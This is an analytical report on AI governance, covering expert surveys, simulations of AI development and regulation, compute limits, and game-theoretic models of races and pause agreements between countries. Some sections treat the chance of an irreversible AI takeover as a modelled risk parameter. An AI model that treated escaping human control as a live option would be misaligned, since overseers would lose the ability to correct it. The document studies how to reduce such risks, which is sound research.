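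Respondents rated how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, which were more specific than "reduce AI accidents" but broader than a single project. They could also suggest other goals, and they described their overall plan for getting through the development of transformative AI. The funding question is closer to a funder's decision than a question about what would work, but a low rating could mean that the goal is useless, unreachable, harmful or already well funded.

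The team left the ratings out of its public report and shared a summary through an online folder, with conditions on passing the information on. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed, but kept the conditions. The openly published record therefore contains the questions and the response rate but no ranking.

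In an online discussion of AI governance research, one critic argued that this kind of survey is the wrong tool for finding good intermediate goals. The critic said researchers should instead reason carefully back from the desired outcome, such as not dying because of AI, to work out what stands in the way. They should also attack each other's proposals and collect information on the available options. The main purpose would be to discover goals and obstacles that nobody has thought of, which a poll on a list of known goals is unlikely to do. The critic did accept that surveys can create common knowledge, so that people know what others think and know that others know it too.

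The best reply is that people who reason backwards reach different conclusions. The same critic saw little reason to care how much computing power Chinese developers would have, unless a legal regime used compute as a major lever. Barnett and Scher also start from the aim of avoiding extinction, but they make control over specialised chips central to their plan. A survey can show whether such a disagreement is widespread or one of the positions is unusual. Surveys can also widen the options, which Rethink Priorities listed among its aims. The proposal for a jointly owned insurer shows that written answers can contain specific ideas missing from the researchers' list.

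The critic seems right about how to find a new intervention point and about the limits of closed questions. But someone has to choose among the proposals that backward reasoning produces, and one researcher's reasoning may contain a mistake that others would notice. It would make sense to ask people for their reasoning first and then have others rate each step. Restricting who can share the results gives up much of the benefit of common knowledge.

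### What an opinion can establish about an effect

When experts compare a world with a policy to one without it, they are estimating the policy's effect, which a correlation alone doesn't show. How good the estimate is depends on their evidence. An engineer who has watched a release deadline shorten a round of testing knows something about how race pressure affects tests. An expert who has only read the same three papers on racing as everybody else adds little evidence beyond those papers.

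Large panels do little to fix shared mistakes. Suppose each of *n* experts makes an error with variance *s*², and any two experts' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If *r* is 0.3, a hypothetical but not extreme value, 68 experts provide about as much information as 3.2 independent ones, and 272 provide about as much as 3.3. Saeri and colleagues' confidence interval for a catastrophe from competitive dynamics, 12.0% to 21.6%, reflects how much the panellists differed, so it does not account for any error they all shared.

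The surveys also involve some of the same people. Eight named respondents to the 2024 survey co-wrote the Delphi study, many of whose authors served on its panel. Its authors also include Jackson, Raman and Murray, who worked on the two proposals for modelling AI risk with Bayesian networks, and Chin, who drew the flowcharts of six catastrophic risks. This overlap is not improper in a small field, but it makes agreement between a survey and one of those models weaker confirmation than it looks.

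Low response rates add another uncertainty. Suppose a quarter of the people invited to a survey reply, and 60% of them favour a measure. If only 40% of the others would have favoured it, support among everyone invited is only 45%. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Only nine of their panellists reported working at a frontier AI company, although those companies' employees probably know the most about how a developer would respond to a new rule.

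General pessimism distorts experts' absolute estimates more than their comparisons. If every expert doubled the true chance of catastrophe in both scenarios, the proportional fall would still be correct. A shared bias towards believing that policies work as intended would distort the comparison itself, so it is more worrying when choosing an intervention.

Surveys may be most useful where they find disagreement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% of respondents thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent. They disagreed more about protests against AI, with 44% expecting the same effect and 35% expecting minimal impact. Nobody should cause an accident to improve governance, but people can organise protests, so finding out which group is right could change what they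 do.

Experts could make that kind of question easier to settle by predicting something observable, such as how many months an audit requirement would add between a model's training and its release, rather than giving ratings like "highly effective" that researchers can't check in the same way. If the requirement passed, researchers could check the predictions and give more weight to the experts who had predicted well.

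## Simulations of how policy changes the pace and danger of AI development

Several groups have built simulations to work out how a policy's effect builds up over time and when a slowdown would do the most good, which expert ratings don't show. The simulations below model a single developer, a single country or the economy as a whole. They include foreign rivals, if at all, only as a limit on how long the leader can wait.

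### From public harm to regulation

The AI Safety Camp team that made the small capacity-and-limiter model in 2026 also built a much larger model of how AI development leads to regulation, which then limits development. It has three nested layers. The reality layer contains the technology and the market. The perception layer contains the harms people experience now and the ones they expect. In the response layer, public concern, activism and industry lobbying shape domestic and international rules, which feed back into the reality layer.

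Four processes drive the model:

- Better AI speeds up AI research and attracts investment.
- Safety research also benefits from better tools and from having more advanced systems to study, but those systems are harder to control.
- As capability grows, losses of control and costs to society create public grievance, which leads to regulation that limits capability.
- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and companies with a stake in growth slow it down.

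Lobbying forms its own reinforcing loop. Faster growth makes the economy more dependent on AI, and this dependence funds more lobbying against limits, which allows more growth. Voluntary commitments can have a similar effect if they persuade politicians that binding rules are unnecessary.

The team's main finding is that the path from an AI incident to a new rule has many steps, and some of the pressure for action is lost at each one. In an invented example with five steps (someone notices the incident, reports it, the public becomes concerned, politicians feel the pressure, and regulators act), if each step passes on 70% of the pressure it receives, only 17% of the original reaches the end. Improving any one step to 90% would raise this to 22%. The example shows why the team considers transparency and fast incident response among the strongest levers in the model. The team thinks amplification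 could matter even more, for instance if the public reacted to what an incident implies about the future, or if politicians acted before voters demanded it.

The chain of steps does not by itself favour transparency, though. In the example, a politician who passes on 90% of the pressure does as much good as a reporting law that passes on the same share. Transparency is the better target only if the early steps lose the most pressure, take the longest or are the easiest to change. The model's builders chose those values themselves and have not yet done a sensitivity analysis. The model also measures capability from 0 to 1, where 1 means AI with full human-level generality, and many of its assumptions no longer hold at that point. It therefore models the years before the takeoff period (the time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all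 cognitive tasks).

### What a slowdown would cost the economy

*GATE* (2025), a model built by the research group Epoch AI, links AI development to economic growth through three modules. In the first, investment in chips, factories, data centres and research produces effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The second converts effective compute into automation. More training compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and more compute for running AI provides more "digital workers" for each of those tasks. The third calculates economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI through the first module.

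In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest and consume to maximize the total value of consumption over time. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid guessing how AI companies would compete, so the model has no rivals. One optional setting makes the planner unsure how much compute will be needed for automation, which tends to make it invest more cautiously. Another makes it ignore part of the wider benefit of research, so it invests too little.

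Several of GATE's settings can stand in for policies. A user could represent slow permits for data centres by raising the cost of expanding compute quickly, or a tax on AI research by making the planner value research less. Users can also choose whether workers whose tasks AI takes over all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good. Epoch AI says that others could extend the model to cover taxes, subsidies and labour market rules.

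GATE can't show whether a slowdown would be worthwhile, because its planner's objective includes only consumption. In the basic version, the planner already chooses the best plan by that standard, so any limit on compute that changes the plan must make the result worse. Comparing that loss with a reduction in catastrophic risk would require an estimate of the risk from another model.

### Whether limiting compute would slow research

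A limit on compute has less effect if better algorithms can make up for it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, represent this as a graph in which each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Their basic model combines three elasticities:

E = e₁ + e₂ × e₃

Here e₁ is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which researchers improve them. In most industries it is well below 1, because the easy ideas run out. The other two effects form a loop. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable (e₃), and more capable AI speeds up the improvement of algorithms (e₂). If E is greater than 1, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating even when compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. If E is less than 1, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls over time.

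With the invented values e₁ = 0.5, e₂ = 0.5 and e₃ = 0.8, E is 0.9, and the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls by about a fifth by the time algorithms are ten times as efficient. If AI systems became better researchers and e₂ rose to 0.7, E would be 1.06, and the growth rate would instead rise by about 15% over the same tenfold gain. If compute were frozen, software progress would peter out in the first case but keep speeding up in the second.

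The elasticities depend on which input is scarce. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, to run the AI systems that assist them and to train the next model. If compute for experiments is scarce, a more capable AI researcher mostly waits for chips, so e₂ is low and a limit on compute also slows software progress. If AI researchers can learn enough from a few small experiments, e₂ stays high and the limit slows software progress much less. If the main constraint is human judgement or good data, a modest cut in compute may change little.

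*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed evidence on whether the need for experiments would prevent an explosive acceleration in AI development. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce one if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they may get better at it.

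Chan and colleagues also discuss estimates of the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, a value above 1 means that progress accelerates, because the growth of the AI workforce more than offsets diminishing returns. The central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If returns stayed that high and nothing else limited progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. However, other limits might well slow it. For example, a training run can take three months or more, and faster researchers do not automatically shorten it.

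Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration in AI development would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much AI is reported to speed up engineers, they roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. This suggests that a limit on compute would do more if it came before the figure reached 15%, when it would reinforce a tendency to slow down rather than have to counteract an acceleration.

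Outsiders can't calculate the figure precisely because companies don't publish the necessary data. Both groups of researchers want to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

### Four ways to slow down the American frontier

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group published in August 2026, sets out four options for the US government:

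| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute goes to serving outside customers | Companies could prepare training data in advance |
| Minimum compute shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Customers could produce training data and send it back |
| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must decide which uses count as AI research |
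| Risk threshold | Each company may cause at most about a 1% existential risk per month | The estimates are subjective, and companies or politicians may try to influence them |

The AI Futures Project would start with a temporary pause, the simplest option, then use either the minimum shares or the lag as an intermediate step, moving towards the risk threshold as the government became able to run it. It is confident that aggressive slowing is worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Its members disagree about whether to start sooner.

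Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. A company that used the compute set aside for safety to improve its models would pay for all of that compute and then have to give the results to its competitors. The rule could start at 5% of compute, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and rise to 25% once it was working.

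The group simulated the minimum shares and the lag with its own model of AI progress. It assumed that the remaining 5% of compute would go to capability research and that spillovers from safety work would add the equivalent of another 5%. Minimum shares add time mostly while AI is still relatively weak. Compared with minimum shares, the lag allows faster progress early on and slower progress later. The lag has a larger effect if the takeoff period would otherwise be short.

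The AI Futures Project would rather gain the time late in AI development, when the dangers are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. This is one reason it prefers the risk threshold in principle. A threshold also rewards a company for making its systems safer in other ways, such as by using a less efficient design that lets people follow the systems' reasoning.

To illustrate the threshold, the group supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A good risk-threshold regime might reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, this 40% would average roughly 1% per company per month. The maximum for any one month would be higher than the average because the early months are less dangerous.

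These figures depend on how long the takeoff period lasts. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk of causing a takeover would together have about a 42% chance of causing one within 18 months and about a 60% chance within 30. A cap that slows development without reducing the monthly risk therefore makes a takeover more likely.

The forecasts behind the projections have also changed a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model had, partly because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In 2026 the group added a simulation of the leading company's training run, because software improvements take effect only once a company has trained a model with them. This let the group project the effect of cutting compute, and it made the simulated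 takeoff somewhat slower. These revisions probably affect any particular date more than they affect the prediction that minimum shares gain time earlier than a lag does.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, is more cautious about slowing AI development. In August 2026 it found good evidence that companies were getting closer to automating AI research, but much less evidence about how far this would accelerate progress or how dangerous it would be. It wants the government to specify in advance which research activities pose severe risks, and to redirect compute and staff only if a company crosses a threshold. Even then, progress might be much faster than today.

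### Gan's model of a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government that slows its own developers may want to promise that the monthly danger will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive too late. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines when a government can keep both promises. The four-part model uses the AI Futures Project's example and represents the rival with a fixed delay of 12 months.

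The first part is compute, K, which doubles every six months. The lab divides it into a share x for capability research, a share s for safety research and the rest for customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff period. Its rate of change, written Ḟ, is

Ḟ = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

The exponent means that halving the compute for capability research slows progress by 29%. φ(F) represents the help researchers get from their own models, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff period. Compute grows as well, so progress speeds up sharply. At full speed, the second half of the rise in capability takes only the last three of the 18 months.

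Safety knowledge, S, grows at a rate that depends on the safety share:

Ṡ = σ × (0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05))

When safety research gets its usual 5% of compute, the bracket equals 1 and the rate is σ. Gan sets σ so that each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Giving all compute to safety research would increase its share twentyfold but make learning only 2.74 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

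The last part is the hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of capability F in the world, which accumulates for as long as the model exists. The term k(F)Ḟ is the step hazard, the danger of training a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. Its total depends on how far capability rises. If development goes twice as fast, the step hazard per month doubles but lasts half as long, so the total is the same. The factor e^(−S) represents the protection from safety knowledge S, and it halves the hazard each time S rises by about 0.69.

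Adding up λ over the takeoff period gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, an H of about 1.39 gives a probability of 75%.

#### Whether the two promises are compatible

The model gives a minimum time for making the final system safe enough:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. (A hazard rate can be greater than 1. A month at this rate would mean a 94% chance of catastrophe.)
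2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Safety knowledge therefore has to reduce the hazard by a factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months. Before rounding, the total comes to 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff period plus the 12 months of delay.
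5. Safety research could therefore be less productive than Gan assumed and still meet the ceiling in time, but only down to 17.2/30, or 0.57 times the assumed value.

Below 0.57, no policy would let the lab keep both promises. Slowing down, pausing or changing the order of the work would not help, because the lab could not learn fast enough even if it did nothing but learn.

In practice the lab also has to develop the system, so it needs safety research to be somewhat more productive than that. Gan gives a policy that works from 0.69 upwards. For the first 12 months, the lab stops capability research and puts all its compute into safety. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. The last system arrives after 30 months, on the deadline. Gan's results do not show whether any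 policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

This policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe if safety research is 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumed. Full speed leaves a 75% chance even if safety research is as productive as Gan assumed, so the policy may reduce the risk by more than the difference between these figures. Customers get no AI services for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the services' value over five years because compute keeps growing, which makes the later services worth far more than the earlier ones.

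If better evidence showed that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumed, a government could choose a policy with only 7.5 months of safety work at the start. The lab could then serve customers while it developed the system, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1%.

#### Which rule does best

Gan also simulated versions of the AI Futures Project's options. The table below shows the results as the probability of catastrophe that remains under each rule. Each rule delays development by up to a year, except the last, which causes no delay. Gan adjusted the hazards so that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe in every column.

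| Rule | Gan's main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 16.4% | 59.7% | 11.8% |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20.2% | 54.2% | 19.7% |
| Pause, with all compute for customers | 62.7% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| Risk ceiling | 64.5% | 99.5% | 10.0% |
| Lag on research models | 68.2% | 87.1% | 56.1% |
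| More safety compute, taken only from customers | 45.9% | 67.6% | 39.1% |

The two rules that put a lot of compute into safety research early do well in all three cases. A pause that sends all the compute to customers helps much less, even though it delays development for just as long, because most of the benefit comes from what the lab learns during the delay.

The risk ceiling, which the AI Futures Project regards as the best option if governments can carry it out well, has the most variable results. In Gan's simulation, the ceiling has no effect until the hazard reaches it, 13 months into the takeoff period. The lab then slows down and stays at the ceiling for more than a year. If safety research is weak, that time adds more danger than the new knowledge removes. If safety research improves along with AI, the time is very valuable and the ceiling does best of all. The AI Futures Project's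 preference for slowing down late is therefore reasonable only if better AI makes safety research much more productive.

A better way for a company to meet the same ceiling is to learn first and develop later. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumed, this policy leaves only a 2% risk. The outcome therefore depends as much on how companies respond to the ceiling as on where the government sets it.

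If safety research achieved nothing, minimum compute shares would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the lag would raise it by 16.8, because the world would spend longer with dangerous systems and learn nothing from the extra time. A short pause at the beginning would still help slightly, because the first system is not very dangerous and the compute that builds up during the pause lets the lab get through the more dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the step hazard. If it more than doubles the hazard, the stored compute could make the pause harmful.

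In the main scenario, the best time to pause for a year of safety work is at the start, which lowers the risk from 75% to 15% if the lab then follows its original development path. Waiting is noticeably better only if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves and half of what researchers learn on early systems stops being useful. In that case, the best time to pause is the tenth month, which results in a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at the start.

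All these results assume that compute grows at the same rate under every rule. But a lab that had to cut its research share from 50% to 7.7%, as in the first row of the table, could restore its full speed by buying 6.5 times as much compute. That would be expensive, but a limit on shares alone would not prevent it.

#### Who should give up the compute

A lab that moves compute from serving customers to safety research does not delay any system, so it keeps its lead over a rival. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates that if customers gave up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe could fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was lower. The lab does best to devote relatively more compute to safety early, when the knowledge gained protects more of what follows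 and customers lose less.

Taking the compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it makes customers wait longer for the finished system and for the compute that finishing it would free up. Gan finds that it is better to take the compute from customers if they could use more than about 63.5% of the lab's compute after the takeoff period. If they could use less than that, finishing early is worth less to them, and some of the compute should come from capability research too.

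### The number nobody has measured

Most of the inputs to Gan's model are illustrative judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the 40%, and stressed that it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger much lower, at 5 to 10%.

Gan used the same example to set the productivity of safety research. For a 12-month pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of research would have to cut later danger by 8.3%. The model can't serve as evidence that a year of delay would help a lot, because Gan built that assumption into it.

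A new calculation with Gan's equations reverses the model's answer by assuming that the same pause would lower the risk only to 60%, instead of the illustrative guess of 40%. Safety research would then remove 3.6% of later danger per month instead of 8.3%. Meeting the ceiling would take more than 31 months even with all compute in safety research and the hazards adjusted so that full speed still carries a 75% risk. The deadline allows only 30 months, so no policy could meet both limits.

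The conclusions depend less on the length of the takeoff period. When Gan doubled it to 36 months, the minimum productivity fell only from 0.57 to 0.50 of the assumed value, and learning first was still the best timing in the main scenario. But the policy that starts with a year of safety work reduced services over five years by 43% instead of 13%, because customers had to wait four years.

The same unknown determines the outcome in the AI Safety Camp model, where safety research has to keep up with systems that are getting harder to control. The AI Futures Project's view that time gained late is worth more also depends on it. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, or how much of what researchers learn from today's systems will apply to much more capable ones. Counting papers or compute would not answer either question, since a large safety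 programme may discover little that prevents a disaster.

Even a rough lower limit on productivity would be useful. In Gan's scenario, a government that could rule out only values below 0.69 would have to accept the policy that reduces customers' services over five years by 13%. If it could rule out every value below the assumed one, it could choose a policy that reduces them by 4.1%, but the risk of catastrophe would be 8% instead of 2% if productivity were exactly as assumed.

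## Models of rival developers and the limits of acting alone

A rule that makes one developer safer can lose its value, or even do harm, if a rival uses the delay it causes to get ahead. Researchers have studied this with two kinds of model. Evolutionary games model how strategies spread among competitors who copy whoever is doing well. Newer simulations follow two countries month by month.

### When regulating a race helps

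*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers compete in pairs to complete *W* steps and win a prize *B*. Safe developers pay a cost *c* in each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move at speed *s* > 1, but they have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their earnings. The two developers also share a small income *b* from intermediate products in each round, and an unsafe developer loses its share if someone discovers that it is unsafe.

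In a short race the prize is worth so much more than the income along the way that *b* and *c* hardly matter. Average earnings per round are then:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/2W | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)sB/W | (1 − p)sB/2W |

If everybody is safe, each developer earns B/2W. If everybody is unsafe, each earns (1 − p)sB/2W. Safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when p > 1 − 1/s. For safety to spread, however, a safe developer must earn more than an unsafe one when it is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. That requires p > 1 − 1/(3s), which is a much higher bar. With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%:

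| Chance of a setback | What developers choose | What pays best for the group | Effect of a safety rule on average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers them |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | Raises them |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

The middle range grows with the number of developers, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the others. Inspections that cost an unsafe developer its income for a round do not change the thresholds, because that income is tiny compared with the prize.

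In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and the problem can reverse. If b = 4, c = 1 and unsafe work has a 60% chance of being discovered each round, developers earn 1 per round when all are safe and 1.28 × (1 − *p*) when all are unsafe. They would therefore earn more by all taking risks if *p* is below 22%. Safety still spreads, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever its unsafe rival is caught. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such a case.

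This conclusion depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues also tried a setback that hurts every developer in the race, and the short-race thresholds stayed the same, but the model leaves out people outside the race. If s = 1.5 and p = 20%, a safety rule lowers developers' earnings, but it would still be worthwhile if each setback also caused outsiders losses of more than a third of the prize. The finding that regulation harms low-risk races is therefore weak evidence against regulating AI that could cause a catastrophe. The finding that competitors may all choose a strategy that leaves them worse off is more robust.

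#### A few well-connected competitors

Real companies do not all compete equally with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues ran the same game on networks where each developer competes only with its neighbours. On a grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbours, the results barely changed. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, unsafe behaviour became less common in short races, and the range of risks that called for regulation shrank but did not disappear.

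Making the best-connected developers permanently safe led many of the others to act safely too. In long races among a thousand developers, doing this to only the most connected one was usually enough to make all the others safe, even when taking risks would have been more rewarding.

A regulator has two reasons to doubt that it should start with the few companies that compete in the most markets. First, the benefit of uneven networks almost vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of competitors. That benefit arises because developers with more competitors take part in more races, so they earn more and attract more imitators. Second, the handful of companies at the frontier compete with nearly all of the others, which makes them more like the fully connected population, where network structure doesn't help.

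### A follower that learns from the leader

Developers in these games copy each other's attitude to safety but not each other's technology. Technology is central to Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which adds a second country to the takeoff model with a hazard rate that Gan had used for a single lab. The leader's capability is *F*. The follower's capability, F_B, grows at the rate

Ḟ_B = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

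The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its compute grows (γ) and as its models become better at helping researchers (φ). The second is diffusion, meaning everything the follower gains from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and stops if the follower takes the lead.

In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, which judged that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China and that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress halted. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in about six months. The 12-month estimate makes sense only if the follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy.

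With constant research speeds, the catch-up time *T* for a gap *G* is

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If research speed is constant, a catch-up time of twice the lead implies that *u* is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. In the full model, where research accelerates, the share is 81%. Nobody has measured the actual share. With the same 12-month catch-up time, the constant-speed share would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

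In this scenario, a leader acting alone can therefore pause for at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. It could slow down for longer only if it kept about 0.85% of its compute in capability research. With 0.5% in capability research and 25% in safety, it would lose the lead after about 20 months.

### How a domestic rule can raise global risk

Gan then applied several domestic rules to the leader while the follower raced at full speed. The table shows the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. The middle columns assume that the danger from both countries ends when one of them completes the takeoff period, perhaps because the winner stops the other. The last column drops that assumption.

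| Rule for the leader | Global risk | Part caused by the follower | Global risk if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Fixed shares: 5% capability research, 25% safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |

In Gan's simulations of a single lab, the ceiling and the lag each lower the risk somewhat. When a rival is racing, both raise the global risk. They slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same level. The world then has two very capable programmes, and the follower has learned about safety only half as fast as the leader. Fixed shares spread the delay over the whole period, so less of it falls at the most dangerous stage.

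This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project's view that slowing down is most valuable late. They differ partly because Gan keeps the productivity of safety research constant, while the AI Futures Project expects better AI to raise it. Gan's ceiling also never changes, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax its limit if China sped up. The 97% is therefore not a forecast for the AI Futures Project's full proposal. It does show that anyone arguing for slowing down late needs to account for what rivals will do in the meantime. The AI Futures Project accepts that extra time at lower capability may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models.

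If the follower carries on after the leader finishes, even a year-long pause leaves a 94% risk, and the outcome depends mainly on the follower's own safety. In a version of the fixed shares that puts 7.7% of compute into capability research, the global risk is 90%. It drops to 51% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, or to 35% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety knowledge. Sharing safety research with a rival may therefore protect the leader more than tightening its own rules would.

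### Reducing what the follower can copy

Much of the spread of AI capabilities between developers comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, and from adopting algorithms discovered elsewhere. Capabilities can also spread through theft, and the AI Futures Project warns that American companies could not currently keep out a determined foreign government. A race could therefore lead to China obtaining the most capable systems almost as soon as American companies build them.

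Gan estimated what would happen if something slowed the follower and the leader used all the extra time to pause for safety research:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Global risk after the longest possible pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months | 18% |

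Hardware restrictions might cause either change to the follower's own research, and better security might cause the change to diffusion. The table does not show that security achieves more for a given effort, because halving diffusion is a large change and Gan did not estimate what any of these changes would require. With a 12-month catch-up time and a six-month lead, a 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. The better argument for security is that a leader can protect its own models directly but can influence a rival's research only from outside.

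Security reduces risk indirectly, by giving the leader time; it does not make any AI system safer by itself. Of the 11-point fall in risk from halving diffusion, about 7 points come from the longer pause, so a leader that kept racing would lose most of the benefit.

Gan's table does not include the possibility that the follower responds by investing more in its own research. Suppose better security cut diffusion by half and the follower did enough extra research to keep its original speed. It would then catch up in 7.6 months instead of 12, because research, unlike diffusion, does not fade as the gap closes. The follower is far from certain to respond this way, since in Gan's equations it would need about ten times its original research compute, but a government could plausibly attempt part of it.

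### Why an agreement can run out of time

If both countries pause and continue safety research, neither gains on the other and the pause can last longer. In Gan's main scenario a joint pause of 12 months leaves a 27% risk, and one of 36 months leaves 2.3%. But each country might cheat, so Gan added a game with these illustrative payoffs:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 for each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
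| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 for each |

Without monitoring, both countries advance and get 1.0. Now let inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, at a cost of 27*m* to each country. A discovery helps only if it comes within a response window of *w* months, while the honest country can still restart in time. The limits on an agreement follow in four steps:

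1. A cheat gets 1.0 if inspectors find the programme in time and 3.2 if they do not, which has probability e^(−mw). Complying pays at least as well if mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.
2. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. This limits *m* to 1.5/27, or about 0.056.
3. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.
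4. The follower's catch-up time sets the window. It is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

The catch-up time shrinks because compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but a country that cheats later has more compute to close it. At month 18.9 the window falls below the minimum, and the burden of monitoring strong enough to deter cheating exceeds the benefit of cooperation.

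| Change to the scenario | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower relies half as much on diffusion but keeps its initial speed | 2.5 |

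Reducing the cost of verification is therefore a separate way to intervene, and engineers can work on it before any negotiation begins. Halving the cost keeps cooperation supportable for as long as the model applies, which is until month 31.8 of the planned 36. After that, the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up. Matched safety research leaves the catch-up time unchanged but makes cooperation safer, so each country has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for inspections.

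At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would have a 32% chance of finding a secret programme in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive to a government with these payoffs, but a government that cheated anyway would probably succeed.

#### What comes from the structure and what from the payoffs

The model's structure implies that if capability stays frozen while compute grows, the time left to respond to a breakout shrinks, whatever the two governments want. It also implies that the monitoring needed to deter cheating rises in inverse proportion to this response time, and that the response time would stop shrinking if the agreement also stopped the growth of compute.

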